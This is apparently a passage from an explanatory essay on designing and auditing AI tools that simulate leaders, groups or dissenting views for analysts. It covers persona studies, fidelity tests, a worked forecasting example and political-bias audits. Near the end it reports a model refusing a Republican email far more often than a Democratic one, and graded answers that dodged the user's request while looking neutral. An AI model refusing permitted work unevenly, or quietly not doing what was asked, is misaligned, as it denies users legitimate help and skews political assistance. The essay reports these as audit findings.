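A better test is to have the tool predict statements or decisions it has not seen. Published tests on heads of government are hard to find. The closest large one, *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025), used 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. The researchers gave a model each member's name, age, country, party and similar facts, along with speeches for and against the proposal with the speakers' names removed. The main model's training had ended before the first vote, so it could not have memorised the results.

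Members voted in favour 77 percent of the time, so a program that always predicts "for" does fairly well. It scores 0.666 on a measure that combines accuracy across the three kinds of vote, where 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.793, which is 38 percent of the way from 0.666 to 1.

Much of this success came from knowing the member's party. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches with ones arguing the opposite, the score of a slightly simpler set-up fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. The model almost never predicted an abstention, and it did worst on far-left and far-right groups. Without a persona, it supported all but four of the 47 proposals, much like the parliament's centre-left and liberal groups. Its predictions were therefore least reliable for the politicians who differed most from its default, and the leader of a hostile state may be even further from that default.

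Leaders also do not decide alone, so a chatbot that imitates only the leader leaves out how the group around the leader affects the decision. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) points out that a simulation of foreign-policy advisers has to specify whose views the leader hears and who makes the final decision. It cites an experiment in which groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, then changed their judgments less when they received new information.

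If a tool predicts later decisions better than a simple rule does, it can probably predict decisions of that kind, but its explanations could still be wrong, and it could still fail in an unfamiliar crisis. One leader also makes few comparable decisions, so a tool can score well by luck. Suppose the rule "he will do what he did last time" is right 70 percent of the time. A chatbot that is no better than this rule would still get at least 17 out of 20 decisions right about 11 percent of the time. An agency could combine results for many leaders, but this would measure how well the method works on average, not how accurate a particular portrayal is.

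### Matching the spread of views

Some tools portray a whole group, such as a country's voters or its army officers. A tool can reproduce the majority view and still misrepresent the group. Suppose 55 percent of a group's members support a ceasefire and 45 percent oppose it. A model that always answers "support" is right about the majority but wrong about the size of each camp by 45 percentage points, while an uninformed guess of an even split would be wrong by only 5.

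In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found this problem in five freely available models. They asked the models to answer 100 US survey questions as members of eight demographic groups, then compared the probabilities the models gave each answer with how real members of those groups had answered. Two of the five models did worse than random answers. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, was good at identifying the majority opinion, but in 88 percent of cases it gave a single answer a probability above 99.9 percent. OLMo-2-7B, a much smaller model, had the smallest error.

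Lutz and colleagues also tested nine persona prompts, combining three formats with three ways of indicating who the person was. The formats were a direct instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person description and a short interview in which the persona had already answered questions about itself. The prompt could describe the group in ordinary words, list categories such as gender, or give only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". The interview format brought survey answers somewhat closer to those of real people. Both the interview format and surnames reduced stereotyped language in the models' self-descriptions.

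Some of the stereotypes were crude. Words such as "resilience" and "strength" were unusually common in the self-descriptions of Black personas, as was "faith" in those of Middle Eastern personas. Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas tended to be the most repetitive. All the prompts were in English, but when one model received a third-person description of a Hispanic person, it wrote 99 percent of its self-descriptions at least partly in another language. When it received the same description in interview format, it wrote all of them entirely in English.

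These self-descriptions are weaker evidence about accuracy than the survey answers, because the researchers did not compare them with what real people write about themselves. Surnames also cause problems, because the models sometimes assumed that someone with a surname associated with Black Americans lived in France.

One likely cause of caricature is that models learn about a group partly from what outsiders write about it. A review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, cites research in which models reproduced outsiders' stereotypes of the groups they were imitating. This is a concern for intelligence agencies because much of the English-language writing about a hostile government comes from its critics.

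A tool that matches a group's survey answers can reproduce roughly how common each opinion is, but it may not be able to explain why people hold those opinions or predict what any one member will do. As with the parliamentary votes, a fair test needs results from after the model's training ended.

### Recognition by people who hold the view

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", which a person passes by arguing for an opponent's position so well that people who hold it cannot tell the person is pretending. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) measured a version of this ability. They asked 600 British people to give three reasons for their own side and three for the other side on veganism, Brexit or Covid-19 vaccines. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them.

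A reason passed if people who held the view rated it at least as highly as the average reason from their own side. The share of opponents' reasons that passed was about 71 percent for veganism, 65 percent for Brexit and 54 percent for vaccines.

The comparison with real members of each side is essential. If a reason passed only when a rater chose "agree" or "strongly agree", non-vegans writing as vegans would pass 71 percent of the time, but vegans writing as non-vegans only 32 percent. The gap arises because non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons that other non-vegans had written, not because vegans understood their opponents less well. When measured against how raters judged reasons from their own side, both groups passed equally often.

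An AI tool could take the same test. For example, business owners could have rated the worries of the Empty Chair tool's invented business owner, mixed in with those of other, real business owners. Anthropic's standing instructions to its model Claude already include being able to pass the test, according to Fortune (2025). But Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated evaluation of whether models treat opposing political views with equal depth and quality. A model can treat both sides equally while misrepresenting both, so a high score does not mean that either side would recognise its own views.

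A tool that passes the ideological Turing test can state reasons that people on the side it portrays accept. It may still give the wrong reasons the most weight, or fail to predict what those people would do. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment in which supporters of each party wrote convincingly as supporters of the other without sharing their values. A model might do the same.

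A model might also pass by writing better than the people it represents. Participants in Herbold and colleagues' study preferred ChatGPT's answers to the real ones, so a tool could make an opponent seem more coherent and reasonable than they are. A policymaker who prepared with that tool might expect too much from a negotiation. It would therefore help to ask raters whether people on their side often give a given reason, as well as whether they agree with it.

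Nobody can recruit suitable raters for an AI portrayal of a foreign leader. Former officials and diplomats who have dealt with the leader could substitute, but their knowledge may be out of date, or they may have their own reasons to describe the leader in a particular way.

### Whether more personas widen the range

Designers often hope to avoid a narrow or stereotyped portrayal by adding detail to each persona or having several personas talk to one another. Yao (2026) tested these changes separately in *More Is Not More*. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions, with personas ranging from none, to one sentence giving an occupation, to a biography of about 150 words. The personas either answered once, answered and then received two neutral follow-up questions, or discussed the question in groups of five. Another model extracted the opinions from the answers, and software measured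 how much those opinions differed in meaning.

The one-sentence description of an occupation produced most of the increase in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not reliably help, and reduced variety on three of the seven models. A full biography helped a little more. Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives or increasing the randomness of its output had a negligible effect.

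Group discussion removed much of the benefit of personas. Personas with full biographies produced 82 percent more distinct kinds of opinion than no persona when each answered follow-up questions alone, 46 percent more when each answered once, and 15 percent more when they held group discussions. Asking the groups to seek disagreement did not make their opinions more varied.

Using many different personas helped more. When Yao divided 20 personas into four groups, between 59 and 82 percent of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. By comparison, two random halves of the answers from a model without a persona differ by about 30 percent on this measure. Discussions and follow-up interviews also produced largely different opinions, so a designer who wants the widest range should combine the results of both.

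These results concern only how many opinions appear. An opinion held by one person in a thousand counts as much as one held by half the population, and even an opinion that nobody holds could count. The designer still chooses the personas, and a badly chosen set can be as one-sided as Team B was. A wide range of opinions is useful for finding blind spots, because an analyst can discard the implausible ones, but it doesn't show what a population thinks.

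### How personas change their minds

Even a varied set of personas may not respond to arguments as people do. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared AI discussions with citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a policy question. Before and after the discussion, participants rate a list of considerations, such as values and arguments, and rank several policies.

Across 1,980 runs, groups of five AI agents without personas were about as respectful and well reasoned as people, but their opinions were far more alike. Before discussion, the average distance between members' survey answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 for people. Mixing models from different developers raised the AI groups' average only to about 9.5.

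Flechtner then ran a smaller pilot of 60 discussions on three topics with two models. He sorted real assembly members' answers into five clusters for each topic and turned each cluster into a persona with its own values. The starting distance rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure. Exaggerated personas would also be further apart than real people, so the increase is not necessarily a success.

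The main outcome measure was the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who think alike about the considerations also want similar policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings of the considerations correlate and how strongly their policy rankings correlate. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between these two correlations. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.6 and their rankings at 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and the index is 0.2. If discussion raises the correlation between their rankings to 0.5, the index rises to 0.8. Two people can disagree and still get the maximum score of 1, for example if both correlations are −0.5.

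| Average change during discussion | People | AI personas |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on considerations | +0.077 | +0.066 |
| Agreement on policies | +0.104 | −0.008 |
| Deliberative Reason Index | +0.099 | −0.058 |

(The human figure for the index comes from all twelve assemblies in the main study, and the other two from the pilot's topics. Chance could explain the last two changes for the AI personas.)

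The personas came to agree more about the considerations, almost as much as people did, but not about what to do. Flechtner concludes that models tend to adjust their considerations to fit their preferences, while people do the reverse. The figures do not establish this, because the personas may have conceded points politely while keeping the policies their instructions implied. The pilot also covered only three topics and two models, too few to show that personas in general behave this way.

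Flechtner argues that the results count against tools that represent missing perspectives, including the Empty Chair. The Empty Chair has a fairly good defence, because its invented stakeholders only have to raise an objection, and people do the rest of the reasoning. The results are a bigger problem for negotiation simulations, such as Forethought's proposed scenario planner, and for an analyst who offers a virtual leader a concession to see whether the leader accepts. Those uses depend on the portrayal changing its position when the real person would.

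## How to design and audit an AI that argues for other views

No complete perspective tool seems to have been tested on real forecasts in a published experiment, so a designer has to build one from findings about its parts. Some of those findings come from experiments with AI models, but others come from student groups or one intelligence agency's experience and may not apply to software.

### A specification

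The rules below are for a tool that helps a small team of analysts whose forecasts guide decisions. Rules marked "analogy only" rest on evidence from people and institutions, and nobody seems to have tested them on an AI tool.

| Choice | Rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the viewpoints | Someone with no stake in the answer, who always includes both directions | Analogy only (Team B) |
| What the AI agents share | Each agent gets some documents that the others lack | Moderate, from AI forecasting experiments |
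| Labels | Every assigned argument carries a label | Arithmetic, plus analogy with laboratory groups |
| Probabilities | Advocates give none, and a separate program makes the forecast | Arithmetic; experiments support recalibrating the forecast |
| When to challenge | When the stakes are high or the team agreed quickly | Arithmetic for stakes, student groups for quick agreement |
| Who answers | A named analyst, in writing | Mostly analogy (Israel), plus one experiment on teams of AI agents |
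| Finding nothing | The tool may report that no good alternative exists | Arithmetic, plus analogy with the Dutch review office |

The people who disliked the 1976 estimate helped choose Team B, and Team B's errors all exaggerated the danger. Whoever picks the viewpoints should therefore have no part in the estimate or the decision, and should write the list before the analysts state a probability. On a yes-or-no question, the tool should always make one case for a higher probability and one for a lower, with the same search time and word limit for each. It should not pad the weaker case to make the two look equal. If a viewpoint belongs to a real leader or group, the tool should speak in their voice only after the portrayal passes a fidelity test. Otherwise, it can just list the arguments.

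The evidence is somewhat stronger for dividing documents among the agents, as InfoDelphi does, than for mixing models from different developers. Dividing documents also needs no extra agents, so it is the better default. An agency can still add a second model if its records show that the two models make different mistakes.

A label might read, "The program had instructions to argue this side, whatever the documents contained." Labels have a drawback, because assigned dissent stimulated less original thinking than sincere dissent in Nemeth's experiments. An agency could test several wordings to see which leads to the most accurate forecasts. An analyst who holds the minority view should write and sign the case for it, because the Korean experiment with secret messages suggests that passing sincere dissent through an AI makes it easier to ignore.

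The advocates supply evidence, and the analysts judge how much more likely each item is if the event is coming than if it isn't. The forecasting program reads both sides' documents but takes no side, and a formula adjusts its forecasts to account for its past errors. Analysts should see the program's forecast only after recording their own. This precaution is based on an analogy with AI agents, whose forecasts grew more alike when they could see the group's average.

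The trigger for a challenge depends on the stakes because even a team that is usually right can make a very harmful mistake. If the team is right 95 percent of the time and a missed attack does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, an objection to "no attack" is worth hearing even if it is as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one. The agency should write down the conditions for a challenge in advance so that nobody can order one just because an answer is unwelcome.

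Israel's devil's advocate unit apparently got no reply to its warnings in September 2023. Under this design, a named analyst has to answer each objection by changing the estimate, giving a reason to reject the objection, or naming evidence that would settle it. A colleague then checks that the reply addresses the objection. A limit of three objections per side keeps the work manageable, though three is a guess.

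The tool also needs a standard for when to report that it found nothing. For example, an alternative might count only if it includes a checkable fact that the analysts had not used and that is at least twice as likely if the alternative is true. A language model can almost always write a plausible paragraph for an alternative, so a person or a separate program should apply this standard, not the advocate. The tool then lists everything it checked, including items that showed nothing.

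### One question from start to finish

Suppose a food ministry is deciding whether to spend $6 million on a wheat reserve. If the country's main supplier restricts exports before July, the reserve will prevent $30 million in losses, so it is worth buying if the chance of a restriction is above 20 percent. The ministry's five analysts agree within ten minutes that the chance is 10 percent.

High stakes and quick agreement both trigger a challenge. A colleague from another department has already asked for a case for each side. Both advocates have the main trade reports, but only one has the supplier's customs notices and only the other has its farming newspapers. They exchange the documents they cite, then write their cases.

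The case for a higher probability includes evidence the analysts had missed, an order by the supplier's customs office for new export-licence forms. The advocate reports that such orders come before 40 percent of restrictions but occur in only 10 percent of seasons without one. That would multiply the odds by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, and raise the chance of a restriction from 10 to 31 percent. The case for a lower probability relies on a forecast of a good harvest, which the analysts had already counted, so the tool records that it found no new case for a lower probability.

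The lead analyst has two days to answer. The customs records show that the office ordered forms in 4 of the last 20 seasons without a restriction, or 20 percent, so the order only doubles the odds. The analysts settle on 18 percent. They then see the forecasting program's estimate of 16 percent.

The minister receives one page with the analysts' 18 percent estimate at the top, followed by the labelled objection and the lead analyst's reply. Both estimates are below 20 percent, so the ministry does not buy the reserve yet. But any new clue that raised the odds by more than an eighth would change the decision, so the ministry asks its embassy to find out whether the supplier is hiring licence inspectors.

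The ministry can judge the tool only by its performance on many questions, so if the supplier restricts exports in May, that will not show that the tool or the analysts failed.

### A control group for the tool

Analysts who use the tool also spend more time on the question and may read new documents. Either could improve a forecast even if the tool's arguments don't. An audit should therefore randomly assign eligible questions to the tool or to a control condition, in which analysts get the same extra half-hour and a neutral summary of the same documents. Analysts in both conditions record a probability before and after. The agency can leave its few most serious questions out of the experiment and use the tool on all of them.

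If scores improve by 0.008 with the tool and by 0.005 in the control condition, advocacy has contributed only 0.003.

### What a gain of 0.008 can hide

Suppose the agency has 200 resolved questions on which analysts used the tool. On 140 of them, the analysts had leaned the right way, meaning that they gave more than 50 percent to what later happened. The tool made their Brier scores worse by an average of 0.01 on these. On the other 60 they had leaned the wrong way, and the tool improved their scores by 0.05. The average gain is

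(60 × 0.05 − 140 × 0.01) / 200 = 0.008.

The gain from the tool depends on how often the analysts lean the wrong way. The tool breaks even when they do so on one question in six, and a better team that does so on one in ten would lose 0.004 by using it. An agency that saw only the average gain might buy the tool for every team, including those it would make worse.

The supplier might prefer to advertise only the improvement of 0.05 on questions that analysts got wrong. That improvement is unimpressive by itself, because anything that makes people less confident helps when they are wrong. For example, suppose the analysts had put 83 percent on the answer they favoured every time. The table compares the tool with three other ways of changing their forecasts.

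| Change to the forecasts | Effect on the 140 (right) | Effect on the 60 (wrong) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | −0.010 | +0.050 | 0.008 |
| Lower every forecast to 80 percent | −0.011 | +0.049 | 0.007 |
| Lower every forecast to 70 percent | −0.061 | +0.199 | 0.017 |
| Lower it to 82 percent when right and 77 when wrong | −0.004 | +0.096 | 0.026 |

Taking three points off every forecast gives almost the same result as the tool, so these scores are no evidence that the tool can distinguish good judgments from bad ones. Lowering every forecast to 70 percent, which is how often the analysts were right, does twice as well without the tool. The tool in the last row does distinguish good judgments from bad ones, because it moves people six points when they are wrong and only one when they are right. An audit should report both parts of the score, how far the tool moved people in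 each group, and what simple recalibration would have achieved.

Two hundred questions are also too few to show whether the tool helps. If the effect varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1, the plausible range for the average effect runs from a loss of 0.006 to a gain of 0.022. The agency would need about 1,200 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 0.008, and about four times as many to compare separate groups of questions with and without the tool.

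### Direction, false alarms and updates

An auditor can detect some faults, such as imbalance, much sooner than a change in accuracy. The auditor can ask the tool to argue both sides of the same question, then compare the number of checkable facts, the hedging and the refusals. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which studies how models' political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt, subtracts the hedging and refusals on the "pro" side from those on the "con" side, so the sign shows which side the model treats worse. The auditor should also report the average size of the gap regardless of sign, because a tool that hedges more on the "pro" side for ten topics and on the "con" side for ten others can have an average gap of zero while being lopsided on all 20.

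A model that is balanced on domestic politics may still treat countries unequally. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests how models treat countries in international conflicts. Two versions of the Qwen3.5 model rejected a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 and 14.2 percent of pairs, while the other models did so in at most 2.8 percent. A perspective tool with this fault might argue that one country will attack but refuse to consider that the other might. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that on disputes between countries with different languages, models tend to support the side whose language the prompt uses, so auditors should repeat the questions in each side's language.

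They should also test the tool in the accounts that people actually use. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton team had 160 Americans ask ChatGPT the same political questions with its memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The result is preliminary and the shift is small, but it runs against the purpose of a tool meant to argue for other views, so turning memory off is a sensible default.

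Suppose the tool warns of a serious alternative on 45 of the 60 questions where the analysts were wrong and 70 of the 140 where they were right. Its false-alarm rate is 50 percent, but its warnings are still informative, because analysts were wrong on 39 percent of the questions with a warning and 18 percent of those without one. If the tool objected every time, analysts would be wrong on 30 percent of the questions with a warning, the same as their overall error rate.

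Tools that portray people need separate checks, such as whether they predict unseen decisions better than a simple rule does and whether people who hold a view accept the tool's reasons for it.

For each question, the agency should log the instructions, the model version, the documents, who requested the challenge, the reply, and the probabilities before and after. It should lock the log before the outcome is known, since people remember their doubts more favourably afterwards. It also has to log questions on which nothing changed, or the auditor cannot calculate how often the tool has any effect.

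Developers may replace a model long before an agency has 1,200 resolved questions. After each update, the agency can rerun the balance and fidelity checks within days. It can also give the new version draft reports, some sound and some with planted errors, and count how often it finds the errors and how often it objects to sound reports. Old forecasting questions are less useful, because the new model may have learned the answers in training. Forethought suggests developing methods on models trained only on data from before a fixed date. For the model in use, the safest test is to run the old and new versions side by side on the next set of questions.

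### Proposals from US intelligence and the Air Force

In June 2026 a researcher at the National Intelligence University proposed safeguards for analysts who use generative AI. Analysts would mark what the AI contributed and describe the prompts. Agencies would use several models along with human judgment, keep requiring human dissent, and train analysts to question AI output. They would also keep audit logs and review cases where AI led to a mistaken judgment.

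Disclosing the prompt of a perspective tool is valuable because it shows the reader that the dissent was assigned. Using several models is weaker protection than it seems, since different models often choose the same wrong answer and the proposal does not require separate evidence. Logs are essential, but the proposed reviews are flawed if they examine only mistakes. In the example above, a reviewer who looked only at the 60 questions the analysts got wrong would see a gain of 0.05, conclude that the tool was excellent, and miss the harm it did on the other 140.

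In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing ask how to check models against Directive 203. They want to know how to verify that a model is objective and independent of political considerations, and that its claims can be traced to sources. They note that models may invent sources and can give different outputs for identical inputs. They pose this as a research question and offer no test.

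Some parts of an audit are fairly easy. To check sources, a reviewer can draw a random sample of claims and see whether each cited document exists and supports the claim. To check political independence, the agency can give the tool the same documents twice and change only a sentence about which answer the minister prefers. If the arguments change more than they would by chance, the tool has failed. Running each question ten times would show how much the answers vary by chance.

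Objectivity is a harder standard to apply because an advocate's case is one-sided on purpose. It makes more sense to judge the whole page the minister receives by that standard, including the opposing case and the analyst's reply.

### AI companies' tests of even-handedness

AI companies already run large tests of political balance. In November 2025 Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests for help on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair written from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for even-handedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, two Claude models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66.

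These scores don't show which side the failures favoured. If a score is the share of pairs that passed, 94 percent means 81 pairs failed, and it matters a lot whether they all favoured the same side. The grading is also less certain than it looks. A GPT-5 grader agreed with Claude on 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 percent, so AI graders are consistent but may share blind spots. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A grader for a perspective tool has to catch this, because an advocate that politely avoids making its case is useless to the user.

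Newer Claude models scored 99 percent for even-handedness in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site ran its own test with 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and graders from outside Anthropic passed two of the Claude models on 34 to 36 pairs. With so few pairs, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 100 percent. The site also asked another model, GPT-6 Luna, to write two matching emails, one Republican and one Democratic, ten times each. The model declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. Asking once for each would have missed that difference about a third of the time.

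OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that varies how slanted the user is. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. The company's models stayed close to neutral on calm questions and showed moderate bias on angry ones, especially angry liberal ones. A perspective tool should be given the same test, since a minister who is already convinced will ask leading questions. But OpenAI left out web search, and a forecasting tool depends heavily on which documents it finds.

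OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers show any political bias. The figure is so low partly because most answers have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts conversations that touch on politics, policy or social issues at about 5.75 percent of US use of Claude. If ChatGPT's share were similar, fewer than about 0.2 percent of its political answers would show bias. That is still low, but other testers have found much more bias.

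In a Washington Post test, ChatGPT's model answered nearly every question with only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides in over 90 percent of its answers (Schaul, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026). In Sweden, researchers compared about 148,000 texts from six models with the parties' positions on 107 issues. Only Grok stood out, and the others were mostly near the middle of Swedish politics (Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026).

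The testers used different questions and definitions of balance, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Staying in the middle may be right for a general chatbot, but a perspective tool has to argue fully for positions far from the middle. Its instructions will also differ from the chatbot's. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users see many models as more neutral after a small change to the prompt, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. An agency therefore has to test the finished tool with the tool's own instructions, rather than rely on the developer's score for the underlying model.

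*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs opposing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and asks the model to argue for and against each one. An agency could adapt this design by pairing two rival countries and asking for the case that each will break a treaty and the case that each will keep it. With all four answers, an auditor can tell whether the tool is harsher on one country or just reluctant to predict bad behaviour by either.

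Tests like these are quick and inexpensive, so they are well suited to checking the tool after each update. They measure whether the tool treats both sides alike, which it can do without improving forecasts.

### Cost, ritual and manufactured doubt

For routine forecasts, the tool wastes analysts' time. The software is cheap, but if five analysts each spend half an hour on each of 200 questions, that takes 500 hours, not counting the time to write replies. In the example, recalibration gained twice as much as the tool and took none of the analysts' time. An agency should recalibrate and average its forecasts first, then save the challenges for decisions like the wheat reserve, where one missed fact could change what the minister does.

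Ritual compliance is harder to prevent. Analysts may learn to type "considered and rejected" and move on. Letting the tool stay silent should help, because people have less reason to ignore objections that are rare. Managers would not notice the problem by counting completed replies, but they can use the planted errors to test analysts too. If analysts reject most objections to these errors, they are not reading the objections, and the agency should fix the process or switch the tool off.

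The most serious objection to an AI that can argue for anything is that people can use it to manufacture doubt. A leader who dislikes an estimate could order a challenge and then announce that the question is open. Challenging only unwelcome estimates causes errors even if every reviewer is honest. Fixed rules for when to run a challenge, cases in both directions and a log of who asked for each challenge make this misuse harder. But the software can't stop someone from copying only the persuasive half of a page, as happened with the leaked Pentagon memo on Iraq and al-Qaeda. The agency can at least put the label and the analyst's reply in the same paragraph as the AI's objection, so that anyone who leaves them out has to do so deliberately.
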